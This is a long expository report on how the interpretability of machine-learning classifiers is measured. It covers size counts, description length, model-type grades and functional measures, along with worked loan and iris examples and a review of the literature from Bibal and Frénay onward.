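# Measuring how interpretable a machine-learning model is: quantitative measures of the model and user tests of its representation

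## The question and the models it was first asked about

The interpretability of a machine-learning model is the degree to which people can understand it. Researchers generally measure it either by computing some property of the model, most often its size, or by showing the model to people and then testing or questioning them.

Suppose a bank has two programs for deciding on loan applications. It tries both on a thousand old applications whose outcomes it knows, and each gets 870 right. One program is a page of yes-or-no tests on income, debts and past payments; the other is a formula with several hundred terms. The programs are equally accurate, so the head of lending, whose staff will have to defend the decisions to customers, wants the one that people can understand. The page of tests seems the easy choice here, but if the tests ran to forty pages, or the formula had only three terms,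 the head of lending would need a way to measure how understandable each program is.

### The models

Both programs are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of features describing a case, like age or income, and assigns the case to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "will repay" or "will default", or "ill" or "healthy". A learning algorithm builds the classifier from examples whose class is already known, and the resulting classifier is called the model.

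A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Bibal (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, shows one for a standard data set of 150 iris flowers, fifty from each of three species. The first test is whether the petal is at most 0.8 cm wide; if so, the tree classifies the flower as setosa. If not, a second test classifies it as versicolor if the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide and as virginica if it is wider. The tree has three leaves, the end points that give the class, and classifies 144 of the 150 flowers correctly. Bibal compares it with a tree that has eight tests and nine leaves and classifies all 150 correctly, though these are the same flowers the algorithm used to build it. He considers the larger tree harder to interpret, but admits that this is an intuition.

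A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements that the reader goes through from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. The small iris tree can be rewritten as a rule list without losing information: if the petal is at most 0.8 cm wide, setosa; otherwise, if it is at most 1.75 cm wide, versicolor; otherwise, virginica. A decision table presents the same information as a grid. Each column shows one combination of conditions with its class at the bottom, and the reader looks up the column that fits the case.

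A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For two features, the score is w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the class depends on whether the score is above or below zero. A weight of zero removes its feature from the formula, so a linear model with few non-zero weights is short to write down.

Support vector machines (SVMs) also compute a score for each case and classify it by whether the score is above or below zero, but training places the boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. The simplest version is again a linear model. The version that allows curved boundaries gives a new case x the score Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b. The xᵢ are the support vectors, which are training examples that the model stores, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of xᵢ. The kernel K measures how similar two cases are, and training sets the numbers αᵢ and b. To follow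 such a model by hand, a reader would have to compare the new case with every stored example.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. The last layer outputs the predicted class. A network can have anywhere from hundreds to billions of weights.

For any given iris, the tree, the rule list and the table all give the same classification. They differ in representation, which here means the form in which a model is written out for a reader. Neural network researchers use the same word for the pattern of activity inside a network as it processes an input, which this report always calls "internal representation".

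### Reasons for wanting a measure

Ties like the bank's are common. Many data sets admit many models of about the same accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), Heile, McTavish and colleagues compute large collections of decision trees that are nearly equal in accuracy. They point out that such a collection lets users apply knowledge and preferences that would be hard to write into the learning algorithm's objective. Models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in complexity. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), very sparse models, which have few parts, perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular data with noise in the outcomes. This claim does not cover images or text, but banks and hospitals mostly have tabular data.

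*Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) gathers reasons from the literature for measuring interpretability, and choosing between equally accurate models is only one of them. The usual example is medicine, where doctors will not accept a predictive model unless they can see how it reached a diagnosis, especially if the diagnosis surprises them. *Are We Really Discovering “Interesting” Knowledge From Data?* (Freitas, 2006) makes the same point about a doctor who would have to recommend surgery based on a black-box model's prediction, but adds that some applications, such as machine-reading postcodes to sort letters, need no understanding at all.

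In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the specific principal reasons when they turn an applicant down. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), guidance from the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, allowed no exception for complex algorithms and quoted the requirement that the reasons describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender can try to extract these reasons from an opaque model with a separate explanation technique, a practice Bibal later called explainability. Bibal and Frénay therefore go a little too far when they infer from duties like these that the model itself must be interpretable. But the lender still has to make sure that the extracted reasons are the real ones, which is much easier with a model that people can read.

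Finding errors is perhaps the most persuasive reason, because of a well-known case. In the mid-1990s a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those who needed it. The neural networks were the most accurate. A rule-based model was less accurate, but anyone could read its rules, and according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* one of them put patients with a history of asthma at lower risk. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017) explained that asthmatics go to hospital sooner and doctors there treat them aggressively, often in intensive care, which brings their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent asthmatics home would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. The neural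 networks had presumably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody knew to look for. The team gave up accuracy to get a model they could check, choosing logistic regression, a linear model whose score converts into a probability.

### The survey of 2016

In a six-page paper, Bibal and Frénay of the University of Namur brought some order to a scattered literature. They divide measures of interpretability mainly by whether the researcher compares models or representations. A model is a mathematical object, so comparing two models requires a quantity, such as the number of nodes in a tree or the number of rules and conditions in a list. They call this the heuristic approach because the quantity is used as a proxy for human understanding and no human takes part. People can look at a representation, so researchers can show them two and ask which is clearer, or have them apply one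 to new cases and record their errors and time.

Each approach has a weakness. Node counts cannot be used to compare a tree with an SVM, which has no nodes, whereas users can compare any two things they can see. But a learning algorithm can keep a node count low while it searches for an accurate tree, and it cannot consult users at every step. User tests can measure errors and the time users take, so Bibal and Frénay's stronger claim, that the user-based approach does not allow anyone to quantify interpretability, is true at most of questions like "which is clearer?".

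They also object that researchers sort models into white boxes (trees, rules) and black boxes (SVMs, neural networks) by intuition, and then measure the interpretability of only the white boxes. Bibal and Frénay (2016) suggest in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, a one-page summary of the survey, that a very simple SVM might be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree. They would prefer to place models on a scale from white to black instead of in two categories.

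Bibal and Frénay's most important finding for what follows is that almost no work connected the two approaches. Researchers had not checked node counts against users' judgments or tried to derive a formula from users' survey answers. In their survey, Bibal and Frénay described whether the heuristics model what users understand as a question "with almost no answer".

Michael Pazzani had made a similar point in 2000, writing that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. Freitas repeated the complaint in 2006. He also doubted that size could be enough, because counting conditions captures a model's syntax but not what the conditions mean. Bibal and Frénay found that authors were still repeating the complaint in 2011.

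There was one early piece of indirect evidence on the other side. Rüping (2006), in *Learning Interpretable Models*, reports a 1999 study in which Katharina Morik and Martin Mühlenbrock wrote out children's explanations of where the sun goes at night as logical rules. The formal complexity of an explanation was related to how often children gave it. Rüping takes this to show that psychology can justify formal complexity measures. The result is encouraging, but the children were producing their own explanations, whereas the head of lending cares about reading somebody else's model.

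Rüping also shows why so few people ran the missing studies. Bibal and Frénay quote his opinion that surveying human experts is the most promising way to measure interpretability, but they omit the end of the same passage, where he concludes that such surveys are impractical. He argues that experts are few and expensive, that the expert who judges the model has often worked on the project from the start, and that it takes a proper test to tell people who understand a model from people who only say they do.

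The shortage persists. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people, and on reading them the team found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported such a test. The true share must be higher, because the search missed user studies that were not mentioned in the expected terms. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user studies in one paper out of five. Even at that rate, most of the field is untested, and testing with users is not the same as comparing users' results with a heuristic measure. The assumption that Pazzani questioned is also still in use. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision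 Trees* (2025) justifies the search for small trees by stating that a tree's size correlates with its comprehensibility, and gives one reference for this.

### Neighbouring terms

Some of the confusion in this literature comes from terminology. Bibal and Frénay treat comprehensibility, understandability and "mental fit" as other names for interpretability. Justifiability, acceptability, usability and interestingness are different properties, but they depend on interpretability because people must understand a model before they can judge whether it has them.

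A model is justifiable if it agrees with what experts already know about the field. In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011) added justifiability as a third criterion alongside accuracy and comprehensibility. They proposed a way to measure it and applied it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company. The asthma rule shows why justifiability needs a separate name, because the doctors understood the rule at once and it was true of the data, but it contradicted what they knew about asthma.

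Acceptability is whether experts will adopt the model. The standard example, which Bibal and Frénay take from Freitas, is a three-node tree that doctors reject because they do not believe medicine can be so simple. Rüping cites a real case, a 1996 report in which experts found short trees "unnatural" although the trees were significantly more accurate than they were. Experiments have since studied plausibility separately, meaning how readily people accept a model as a convincing explanation. According to Bibal and Frénay, an acceptable model has to be interpretable, but that can hold only where the user is accountable for the decision, since the post office, for example, accepts its postcode reader without understanding it.

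Usability is harder to define. Bibal and Frénay write in their summary that a model is not usable if people reject it despite an acceptable accuracy. Their example is the same over-simple medical tree that illustrates acceptability in the survey, so the two terms may mean the same thing. Interestingness is clearer. An algorithm once found the rule "Men don't give birth" in census data, and Freitas uses it to show that a pattern can be accurate and perfectly comprehensible but uninformative to the user. In another study he cites, the user found 220 of 29,050 rules interesting.

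### Rüping's three goals

Rüping does not treat interpretability as a single property. His thesis names three connected and sometimes competing goals: understandability, accuracy and efficiency.

Rüping treats understandability as central to interpretability. In his account, people understand a model if they can relate it to things in the world and reason about its consequences. They do not need to know how the algorithm produced the model, or to believe it. He gives the example of the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly", which anyone can understand, including its consequences for aircraft safety, although hardly anyone would believe it.

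He adds accuracy because one can always produce a trivial model that is easy to understand but has no connection to the data. A program that grants every applicant a loan would rank first if models were judged only on interpretability, so a measure of a model's interpretability is meaningful only when considered together with how well the model fits the data.

Rüping includes efficiency because he thinks of data analysis as a back-and-forth, in which users inspect a model, change something and look again. Their time is limited, so the methods that make a model more understandable must run fast enough to keep up with them. Bibal and Frénay describe Rüping's efficiency as the time a user has to grasp the model, although he meant the speed of the software. They argue that any model would count as understandable if users had infinite time. The argument is sound, and the definition that Bibal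 proposed in 2020 keeps the time limit. It says that a model is interpretable if users with a certain level of expertise can understand it, through its representation, within a given time.

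## What is being measured: function, model, representation or display

In Bibal's definition, users understand a model through its representation, so a score for interpretability could depend on the model, the representation, or both. It helps to separate four things. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, which for the bank determines who gets a loan. The model is the trained object that computes the function, such as a decision tree with particular tests in a particular order. The representation is the model's written form, such as a tree, a table or a list of rules. The display is how that representation looks on the page or screen, including layout, colours and labels.

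### One rule written in two ways

Suppose the bank approves applicants who have a steady job (A) and no missed payments (B), and also applicants who own a home (C) and have low debts (D). It refuses everyone else. In shorthand, it approves if (A and B) or (C and D). This can be written as 2 rules with 4 conditions in total, "if A and B, approve" and "if C and D, approve", with refusal as the default.

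A decision tree can express the same policy by testing A, B, C and D in that order. Applicants who pass A and then B reach a leaf that approves them. Applicants who fail either test can still qualify through C and D, but the branches of a tree never rejoin, so the tree needs one copy of the C and D tests for people who failed A and another for people who passed A and failed B. Each copy has 2 tests and 3 leaves, so the whole tree has 6 tests and 7 leaves. The tree and the rules give every applicant the same decision.

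The gap widens quickly with more pairs of conditions. With k pairs there are k rules, but the tree has L(k) = 2^(k+1) − 1 leaves. This follows because putting a new pair at the top of the tree adds one approving leaf and requires two copies of the old tree, so L(k) = 2L(k−1) + 1. With no pairs, the tree is a single refusing leaf, so L(0) = 1.

| Pairs | Rules | Conditions in the rules | Tests in the tree | Leaves in the tree |
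|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 62 | 63 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 2,047 |

Testing the conditions in a better order would not keep the tree small. The bank refuses every applicant who fails exactly one condition in each of the k pairs, and there are 2^k such profiles. The path to a refusing leaf must include a failed condition from every pair. Any two of these profiles fail different conditions in at least one pair, so they cannot end at the same leaf. With ten pairs, the rules contain only 20 conditions, but any tree has at least 1,024 refusing leaves.

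"Size" therefore belongs to a representation. The function itself has no size until someone says what form to write it in.

One could try to avoid this problem by agreeing on a standard form. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) discusses two candidates. The first is the shortest set of rules that computes the function. This gives every function a definite size, never larger than that of a tree for the same function, but the shortest set is computationally very hard to find and may not be unique. The second is the Blake canonical form, which lists every minimal rule. A rule is minimal if its conditions guarantee the decision but would no longer do so if any one of them were dropped. Each function has exactly one such list. For the loan policy, it consists of the same two approval rules as before.

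For other functions, the canonical form is much larger than a tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes, counting leaves, for which the list has at least 2^r rules. At r = 10, the tree has 63 nodes and the list has at least 1,024 rules. A standard form does give each function a size, but the choice of form determines which functions count as large.

### Changing one level at a time

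The function can change while every count stays the same. If the bank swaps B and D, so that it approves (A and D) or (C and B), there are still 2 rules and 4 conditions, and the tree still has 7 leaves. But different people get loans, and the accuracy may be much worse.

The model can also change while the function stays fixed. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest case, a policy of the form "A and B". One tree tests A first and the other tests B first. Both have two tests and three leaves, and they make the same decision for every applicant. But they differ in Gini importance, a common score that credits each feature with the reduction in class mixing from its test. Suppose half of all applicants satisfy A and, independently, half satisfy B, so that the bank approves a quarter. The Gini measure of mixing, 2p(1 − p)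 where p is the share approved, starts at 0.375. The first test reduces the average to 0.25, and the second reduces it to zero. The feature tested second therefore gets twice the credit of the feature tested first, so the two trees rank the features in opposite orders.

Two other importance scores are the same for both trees because they use only the model's outputs. Permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions become after shuffling the values of one feature, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features.

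Such duplicates are common. McTavish and colleagues collected all trees at most three tests deep that scored within 0.02 of the best, where the score combines errors with a penalty for each leaf. On a data set about rearrest after prison, they found an average of 12,785 trees but only 2,135 different functions. On a data set about whether people accept coupons, they found 666 trees and 55 functions. Some of the surplus is trivial, because many trees end in a test that gives the same answer either way, but excluding those trees still left 3,913 for the rearrest data. Interpretability is a useful tie-breaker because there are many equally accurate models to choose from, but some of these models are therefore just different ways of computing the same function.

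That choice can still matter to the person applying the model. If the clerk knows that an applicant has missed payments but has no information about employment, the clerk can't get past the first test in the tree that starts with A, even though refusal is already certain. The other tree gives the answer immediately.

The representation changes when the bank stores the seven-leaf tree but prints it for its staff as two rules. The display changes if the bank prints the tree across four pages or replaces "owns a home" with a column code. The tree would still have seven leaves and the same accuracy. Only experiments that vary the display can show how much the difference matters to readers.

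### The same information, but more work

Form matters to a reader because two representations can contain the same information but differ in how easily the reader can draw inferences from them. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if everything that can be inferred from each can also be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, a reader can infer the same things easily and quickly from both.

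The ten rules and the 2,047-leaf tree are informationally equivalent, but whether they are computationally equivalent depends on the task. To classify one applicant from the rules, a reader starts at the top, abandons each rule at its first failed condition and moves on to the next. One path of the tree contains the same tests in the same order, at most 20 of them. The tree has about two hundred times as many leaves as there are rules, but a reader who has it in front of them needs no more tests to decide a single case.

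The rules and the tree make different questions easier to answer. A manager who wants to know all the ways to get a loan can read ten lines of rules or collect 1,023 approving leaves from the tree. A refused applicant may instead want to know all the ways to be turned down. In the version with four conditions, the tree has a leaf for each of the four ways, such as "no steady job and no home". The rules cover all four with the default, so the reader has to work them out. Larkin and Simon describe a similar contrast in geometry. A sentence stating that a line crosses two parallel lines does not mention the eight angles this creates, so a reader has to infer them, whereas anyone who looks at the drawing can see them.

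Larkin and Simon also stress that how easy a notation is to use depends on the reader's skills. Someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic struggles to read it in Roman letters. A chess expert sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only separate squares. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the skills that would make a diagram useful to them. If ease does depend on the reader, the bank cannot learn from a test on engineers which form will suit its clerks. The paper's detailed evidence comes from computer models of problem solving, so it explains how such differences can arise but does not show how large they are in people.

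Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, also find that the usual talk of transparent models leaves out the reader's part. They argue that transparency is necessary for comprehensibility but does not guarantee it. A transparent model's parts and workings are open to inspection, but people understand it only when they reason about what they see, using what they know of the context. Their example is a very large decision tree in which every test is readable, yet nobody can grasp the whole. They propose to restore its interpretability by extracting short rules from it. Reducing 2,047 leaves to ten lines does this. A second example shows that size is not the only obstacle. A linear model with very few terms is still hard to understand if each term stands for a complex quantity that an algorithm has constructed and nobody can name.

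Readers can also misunderstand a transparent model while feeling that they understand it. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which people asked to identify the most important feature in a drawing of a decision tree tended to choose the one at the top. In the "A and B" trees above, that choice is wrong by either score, because Gini importance ranks the top feature lower and permutation importance ranks the two features equally. Readers can see the whole tree, but its shape suggests an order of importance that the function does not have.

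Sokol and Vogt present a position paper with no new experiments. Their examples alone seem enough to support the claim that transparency is not sufficient. Their claim that it is necessary seems less secure, because they accept that people can learn true things about a closed model by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. This gives only partial knowledge, so the claim that transparency is necessary is best read as applying to understanding a whole model.

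### Are there only comparisons of representations?

Near the end of their survey, Bibal and Frénay remark that one could argue that nobody ever compares models for interpretability, only representations. They do not spell the argument out, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. A model is interpretable to the degree that people can understand it.
2. People never meet a model directly; they meet it written out in some form.
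3. How well they understand it depends on that form, even if the function stays the same.
4. Therefore any comparison of interpretability is a comparison of representations.

They then suggest that people may only ever compare displays, because the same representation can be clear or very hard to understand depending on how someone draws it.

The premises are mostly sound. Premise 2 has an exception, since a clerk can get to know a model by trying out applicants on it, without seeing its workings. The loan example and Larkin and Simon's account support premise 3. But the conclusion does not follow, because understanding can depend on both the form and the model. Agronomists compare seeds by sowing them in the same soil, even though crop yields also depend on the soil. Similarly, a researcher can draw a tree with 3 leaves and a tree with 300 in the same style and attribute any difference in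 users' results to the trees. The premises do establish that a user test always measures a model through some representation, so the researcher has to hold the representation fixed or acknowledge that it varied.

Keeping the display the same is harder when the models are of different types. Garczarek (2002), in *Classification Rules in Standardized Partition Spaces*, notes that every classification method has its own way of coding the relation between features and classes. Most classifiers, however, calculate how strongly a case belongs to each class and choose the class with the highest value. Garczarek rescales these membership values to make them comparable across methods, then places the same test cases in one standard space for each classifier. An SVM and a tree can then be shown in the same kind of picture. The picture shows how the classifiers treat the cases but leaves out the steps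 by which they get there, which are often what the reader wanted to understand.

The argument largely extends to heuristic measures that count parts, even though they involve no reader. A node count, for example, appears to score a model but largely scores a representation of it. Bibal and Frénay themselves note that description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down, depends on the chosen coding scheme. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) computes a "representation complexity" for a small network that recognises animals and colours, counting 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each box or wire in its diagram. Rewriting the network to separate the animal path from the colour path reduces the total from 2,096 bits to 1,824 and then 1,744. A different number of bits per box would give different totals, and perhaps smaller reductions.

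Researchers who measure interpretability by counting a model's components often compare only models of the same type. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees, but do not compare the two numbers because they see no direct way to compare interpretability across model types.

Still, the charge of covert scoring depends on what "model" means. A trained tree has seven leaves in the computer's memory whether or not anyone prints it, so the leaf count is a fact about the trained object. The count can measure interpretability only if the reader will see the model in that form, so it is the wrong count for a bank that prints two rules. A defender of the argument could reply that the tree in memory is another representation. But then "model" can only mean the function, which makes the argument's conclusion true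 by definition.

Measures computed from the function alone don't depend on how the model is written. The loan policy depends on the same four features in any form, and their permutation importance doesn't change either. Whether such measures capture interpretability is disputed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the function as a complete description of what a language model does, but holds that interpretability requires understanding the process that computes it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) likewise treats interpretability as mainly a feature of the model's form, not of the particular values it takes.

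*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) instead defines interpretability for functions. Roughly, a function is interpretable to a user if translating its input into the user's terms and letting the user work out the result always gives the same answer as running the function and translating its output. The definition does not refer to leaves or rules. But the paper concedes that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user. Interpretability in practice therefore depends heavily on the translation, much as it depends on the representation in other definitions.

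It seems safer to use a function-level number only as a lower limit on what every reader has to deal with. Any complete account of the loan policy has to mention all four features, whatever notation it uses. The form of the account determines how much more work a reader has to do beyond that limit.

### Choosing the representation first

If the form of representation matters this much, it may be better to choose it before training a model. Bibal and Frénay draw a procedure for this from the statisticians Claus Weihs and Ursula Sondhauss. The analyst first finds the type of representation that a given group of users understands best, then chooses the most accurate type of model that can be represented that way. Usually, analysts pick an accurate model first and only then look for a way to show it to people.

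In *Business phase classification and prediction*, Weihs and Sondhauss (2000) compared methods for classifying the phases of the German business cycle from 13 economic variables. They wrote that no accepted general measure of interpretability existed across methods, and that they did not believe one was really needed. They preferred ratings tailored to the problem and to the people who would receive the results. In *Combining Mental Fit and Data Fit for Classification Rule Selection*, Sondhauss and Weihs (2001) defined interpretability as a combination of comprehensibility and reliability, so an account of the data must be both clear to its users and supported by the data.

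With this procedure, the head of lending can test trees, tables and rules on her staff once, and then let the learning algorithm search among thousands of models without consulting anybody. This partly answers Rüping's objection that experts are too few and too expensive to question about every model.

It works only if she also sets a limit on size. Any tree can be rewritten as rules, so "a model that can be put in rules" excludes no tree, not even one that would fill forty pages. The best form for a tree with seven leaves may not be the best for one with seventy, so the staff need to see examples about as large as the models they will get.

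The choice of form also affects which policies the algorithm can find. Suppose the staff prefer trees and she allows at most ten leaves. The policy with three pairs of conditions needs 15 leaves in the order used above, and more than ten in any order, so the search cannot find it, however accurate it is. If the staff preferred rules and she allowed ten conditions, the same policy would fit, because it has only six. She should therefore train models under both limits before choosing a form, to see how much accuracy she would lose by using the one the staff prefer.

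## Measures computed from the model

A limit of ten leaves or ten conditions is a simple measure of interpretability. Other measures that need no users count bits, grade whole types of model, describe the shape of the model's function, or rate how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about the model. What each measure scores determines which models it can compare.

### Counting parts

For a tree, researchers usually count the leaves or the nodes (tests and leaves together), or measure the depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. For rules, they count the rules or the conditions. For a linear model with weights w₁ to wₚ, they count the nonzero weights, written ‖w‖₀. The seven-leaf tree for the loan policy "(A and B) or (C and D)" has 13 nodes and a depth of 4.

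These measures depend on the form in which a model is written, so they can be used to compare two trees or two rule lists, but not a tree with a linear model. The loan rules have four conditions, and a linear model with four non-zero weights has the same number of parts, but it takes more work to apply. A reader only has to check whether each condition is true, but has to multiply each weight by its input and add the result to a running total.

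Researchers still routinely use counts of model size to measure interpretability. Billa et al. compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, in more than 700,000 training runs. They relied on such counts because many other aspects of interpretability depend on subjective human judgement, but they compared the methods mainly by accuracy. They found that methods designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train. Size also matters to researchers who evaluate explanations of black-box models. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on metrics that need no users, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and classified them by seven qualities, including parsimony.

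A plain count gives every part the same importance, although most applicants may never reach the deepest leaves of a tree. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes to weight each rule by how often it applies. If rule r has n(r) conditions and covers a share cov(r) of the training cases, then

CREP = Σᵣ n(r) · cov(r),

short for "complexity of rules with empirical probability". Each path of a tree counts as one rule. In a rule list, a case reaches a rule only after failing the earlier ones, so n(r) includes the conditions of all earlier rules.

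Suppose half of all applicants satisfy each of A, B, C and D, independently. The paths of the loan tree have between two and four tests, and the average over applicants is 2.625. In the rule list, a quarter of applicants meet the first rule (2 conditions), 3/16 are approved by the second (4 conditions), and the other 9/16 reach the default (also 4), so the average is 3.5. CREP therefore ranks the seven-leaf tree ahead of the two rules.

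In the paper's experiments on ten data sets, a method that builds rule lists often produced the fewest rules but tended to have a high CREP. The paper concludes that trees are the better choice where interpretability matters. But a clerk makes the same tests with either form, 2.625 on average, so the whole difference in CREP comes from counting conditions in the list that the clerk can skip. The paper supports its measure by inspecting the rules for two of the data sets, without testing any readers.

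### The limit of seven

A count shows which of two trees is smaller, but the head of lending also needs to know how many leaves are too many. Some researchers take a cut-off from psychology. Bibal and Frénay report that several heuristics rest on the idea that people can deal with only seven things at once, plus or minus two, and that Weihs and Sondhauss therefore set a maximum of seven dimensions. *No silver bullet* (2023), a paper on explaining trees and rules, still refers to this idea when warning that a long explanation may be more than a person can grasp.

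The source, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), concerns two limits. The span of absolute judgement is how many values of a quality, such as the pitch of a tone, people can tell apart when they are given them one at a time. The span of immediate memory is how many items people can repeat after hearing a list once. Reading a tree is unlike both tasks because the tree stays on the page while the reader works through it.

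Miller also emphasised that people stretch these limits by combining several dimensions and by grouping items into larger chunks. A maximum of seven dimensions is therefore an odd lesson to take from him, since he thought extra dimensions help people take in more. Chunking makes any fixed count doubtful too, because an experienced loan officer may read "steady job and no missed payments" as the single idea "reliable payer". Miller suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", though he withheld judgement on whether they had a common cause.

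The paper supports a weaker claim, that people have trouble when they must keep many separate results in mind. How often this happens depends on the task. A clerk following one path through a tree has to remember only the current position, however many leaves the tree has, while a manager summarising the whole policy has to remember much more.

### Syntax without meaning

Freitas objects that size measures a model's syntax and ignores its meaning. A condition adds one to the count whether it is "has missed payments" or an unexplained column code. The paper that introduced CREP gives an example, from German credit data, of two kinds of condition that a count treats alike, although its own measure has the same weakness. One rule list tests whether the loan is above or below 10,841.5, and a reader cannot tell why the algorithm chose that number. Another set of rules mostly uses categories, such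 as whether the applicant has a current account.

Freitas also contrasts a user who felt overwhelmed by 41 rules with the one who worked through 29,050 in search of interesting ones. This suggests that any universal limit on the number of rules would be arbitrary. Size may still matter, because these were different people with different purposes, and the first might have coped better with 20 rules.

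The objection therefore applies most strongly to size used as an absolute score. If two trees use the same features and the same staff will read them, the meaning of the conditions is roughly constant and the smaller tree could well be easier to understand, though only experiments can settle whether it is.

### Counting bits

Description length measures a model's size in bits rather than by its number of parts. It comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one with the shortest total description, counting both the model and the corrections needed to recover the data from it. For interpretability, only the length of the model's description is relevant.

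Consider a code for trees that test four yes-or-no features. It uses one bit per node to mark it as a test or a leaf, two bits per test to name the feature, and one bit per leaf to give the decision. A tree with t tests has t + 1 leaves, so its length is

(2t + 1) + 2t + (t + 1) = 5t + 2 bits.

The loan tree has six tests and takes 13 + 12 + 7 = 32 bits to encode. An alternative tree with five tests takes 27 bits, so it ranks as simpler.

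A different code can reverse this and make the loan tree the simpler one, without changing either tree. The loan tree contains the tests on C and D twice, and a code with a "copy" instruction can write them once. Suppose the new code marks a test with one bit and a leaf or a copy with two. Naming a feature still takes two bits, giving a decision takes one, and a copy needs two more bits to name the test where the copied part begins. The loan tree then has four tests at 3 bits each, four leaves at 3 bits each and one copy at 4 bits, a total of 28 bits. If the rival tree has no repeated parts, its five tests and six leaves take 33 bits.

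In principle, description length can compare any two models, since a computer can store both as bits. But comparing a tree with an SVM requires a code for each, and the number of digits allowed for the SVM's parameters could decide the result. Bibal and Frénay conclude that this dependence on the code restricts the measure to models of one type. Even within one type, it measures the length of a representation under a chosen code, and a representation that is short for a computer may be awkward for a person to read. For example, a copy instruction saves bits but makes the reader look back for the part being copied.

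### Grading types of model

Backhaus and Seiffert worked on spectral data, where each case is a measurement across many wavelengths. Several methods compete in this area, so they needed to compare different types of model. They complained in an abstract for *Quantitative Measurements of model interpretability for the analysis of spectral data* (Backhaus and Seiffert, 2013) that judgements of interpretability were still more or less subjective. *Classification in high-dimensional spectral data* (Backhaus and Seiffert, 2014) evaluates accuracy, interpretability and model size together on three real data sets.

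One interpretability grade gives a model a point for each of three abilities: selecting features from the input, providing typical data points for each class, and encoding information about the boundary between classes directly in its parameters. An SVM gets one point, for the third ability, because its stored support vectors and kernel describe the boundary. A decision tree would presumably get two points, because it selects features and its tests define the boundary, but it stores no typical cases.

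The grade can thus compare a tree with an SVM, which a node count cannot. But it scores what a type of model can do, so trees with 3 and 300 leaves get the same grade. If trees do get two points, even the simplest SVM ranks below the most complex tree.

Adding up the points also assumes that the three abilities are equally valuable. A chemist may well want to see a typical spectrum for each material, but the bank's clerks have to justify individual decisions, so a typical applicant is probably less useful to them than a clear boundary.

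### Measuring the function

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, avoid the question of form by looking only at how a model's output responds to its inputs. They split the prediction function f into an average, a separate effect for each feature, and a remainder:

f(x) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + interactions.

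An interaction means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The separate effects come from accumulated local effects, a technique that moves one feature in small steps, averages the resulting changes in the prediction over cases near each step, and adds up the averages to form a curve. Three numbers are then computed.

The first measure is the number of features the model uses. The procedure samples cases, swaps the value of one feature for a value from elsewhere in the data, and counts the feature as used if any prediction changes. For decision trees on Boston housing data, the count was off by 0.28 features on average with a sample of 10 cases and had no error with a sample of 500.

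The second is interaction strength, the share of the variation in predictions that the separate effects fail to reproduce. If g(x) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), then

IAS = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f₀)².

A purely additive model scores zero. The third number, main effect complexity, is the average number of parameters needed to approximate each curve fⱼ with straight segments, and a straight line scores 1. Molnar and colleagues add segments until the approximation accounts for 95% of the curve's variation, and they give features with larger effects more weight in the average.

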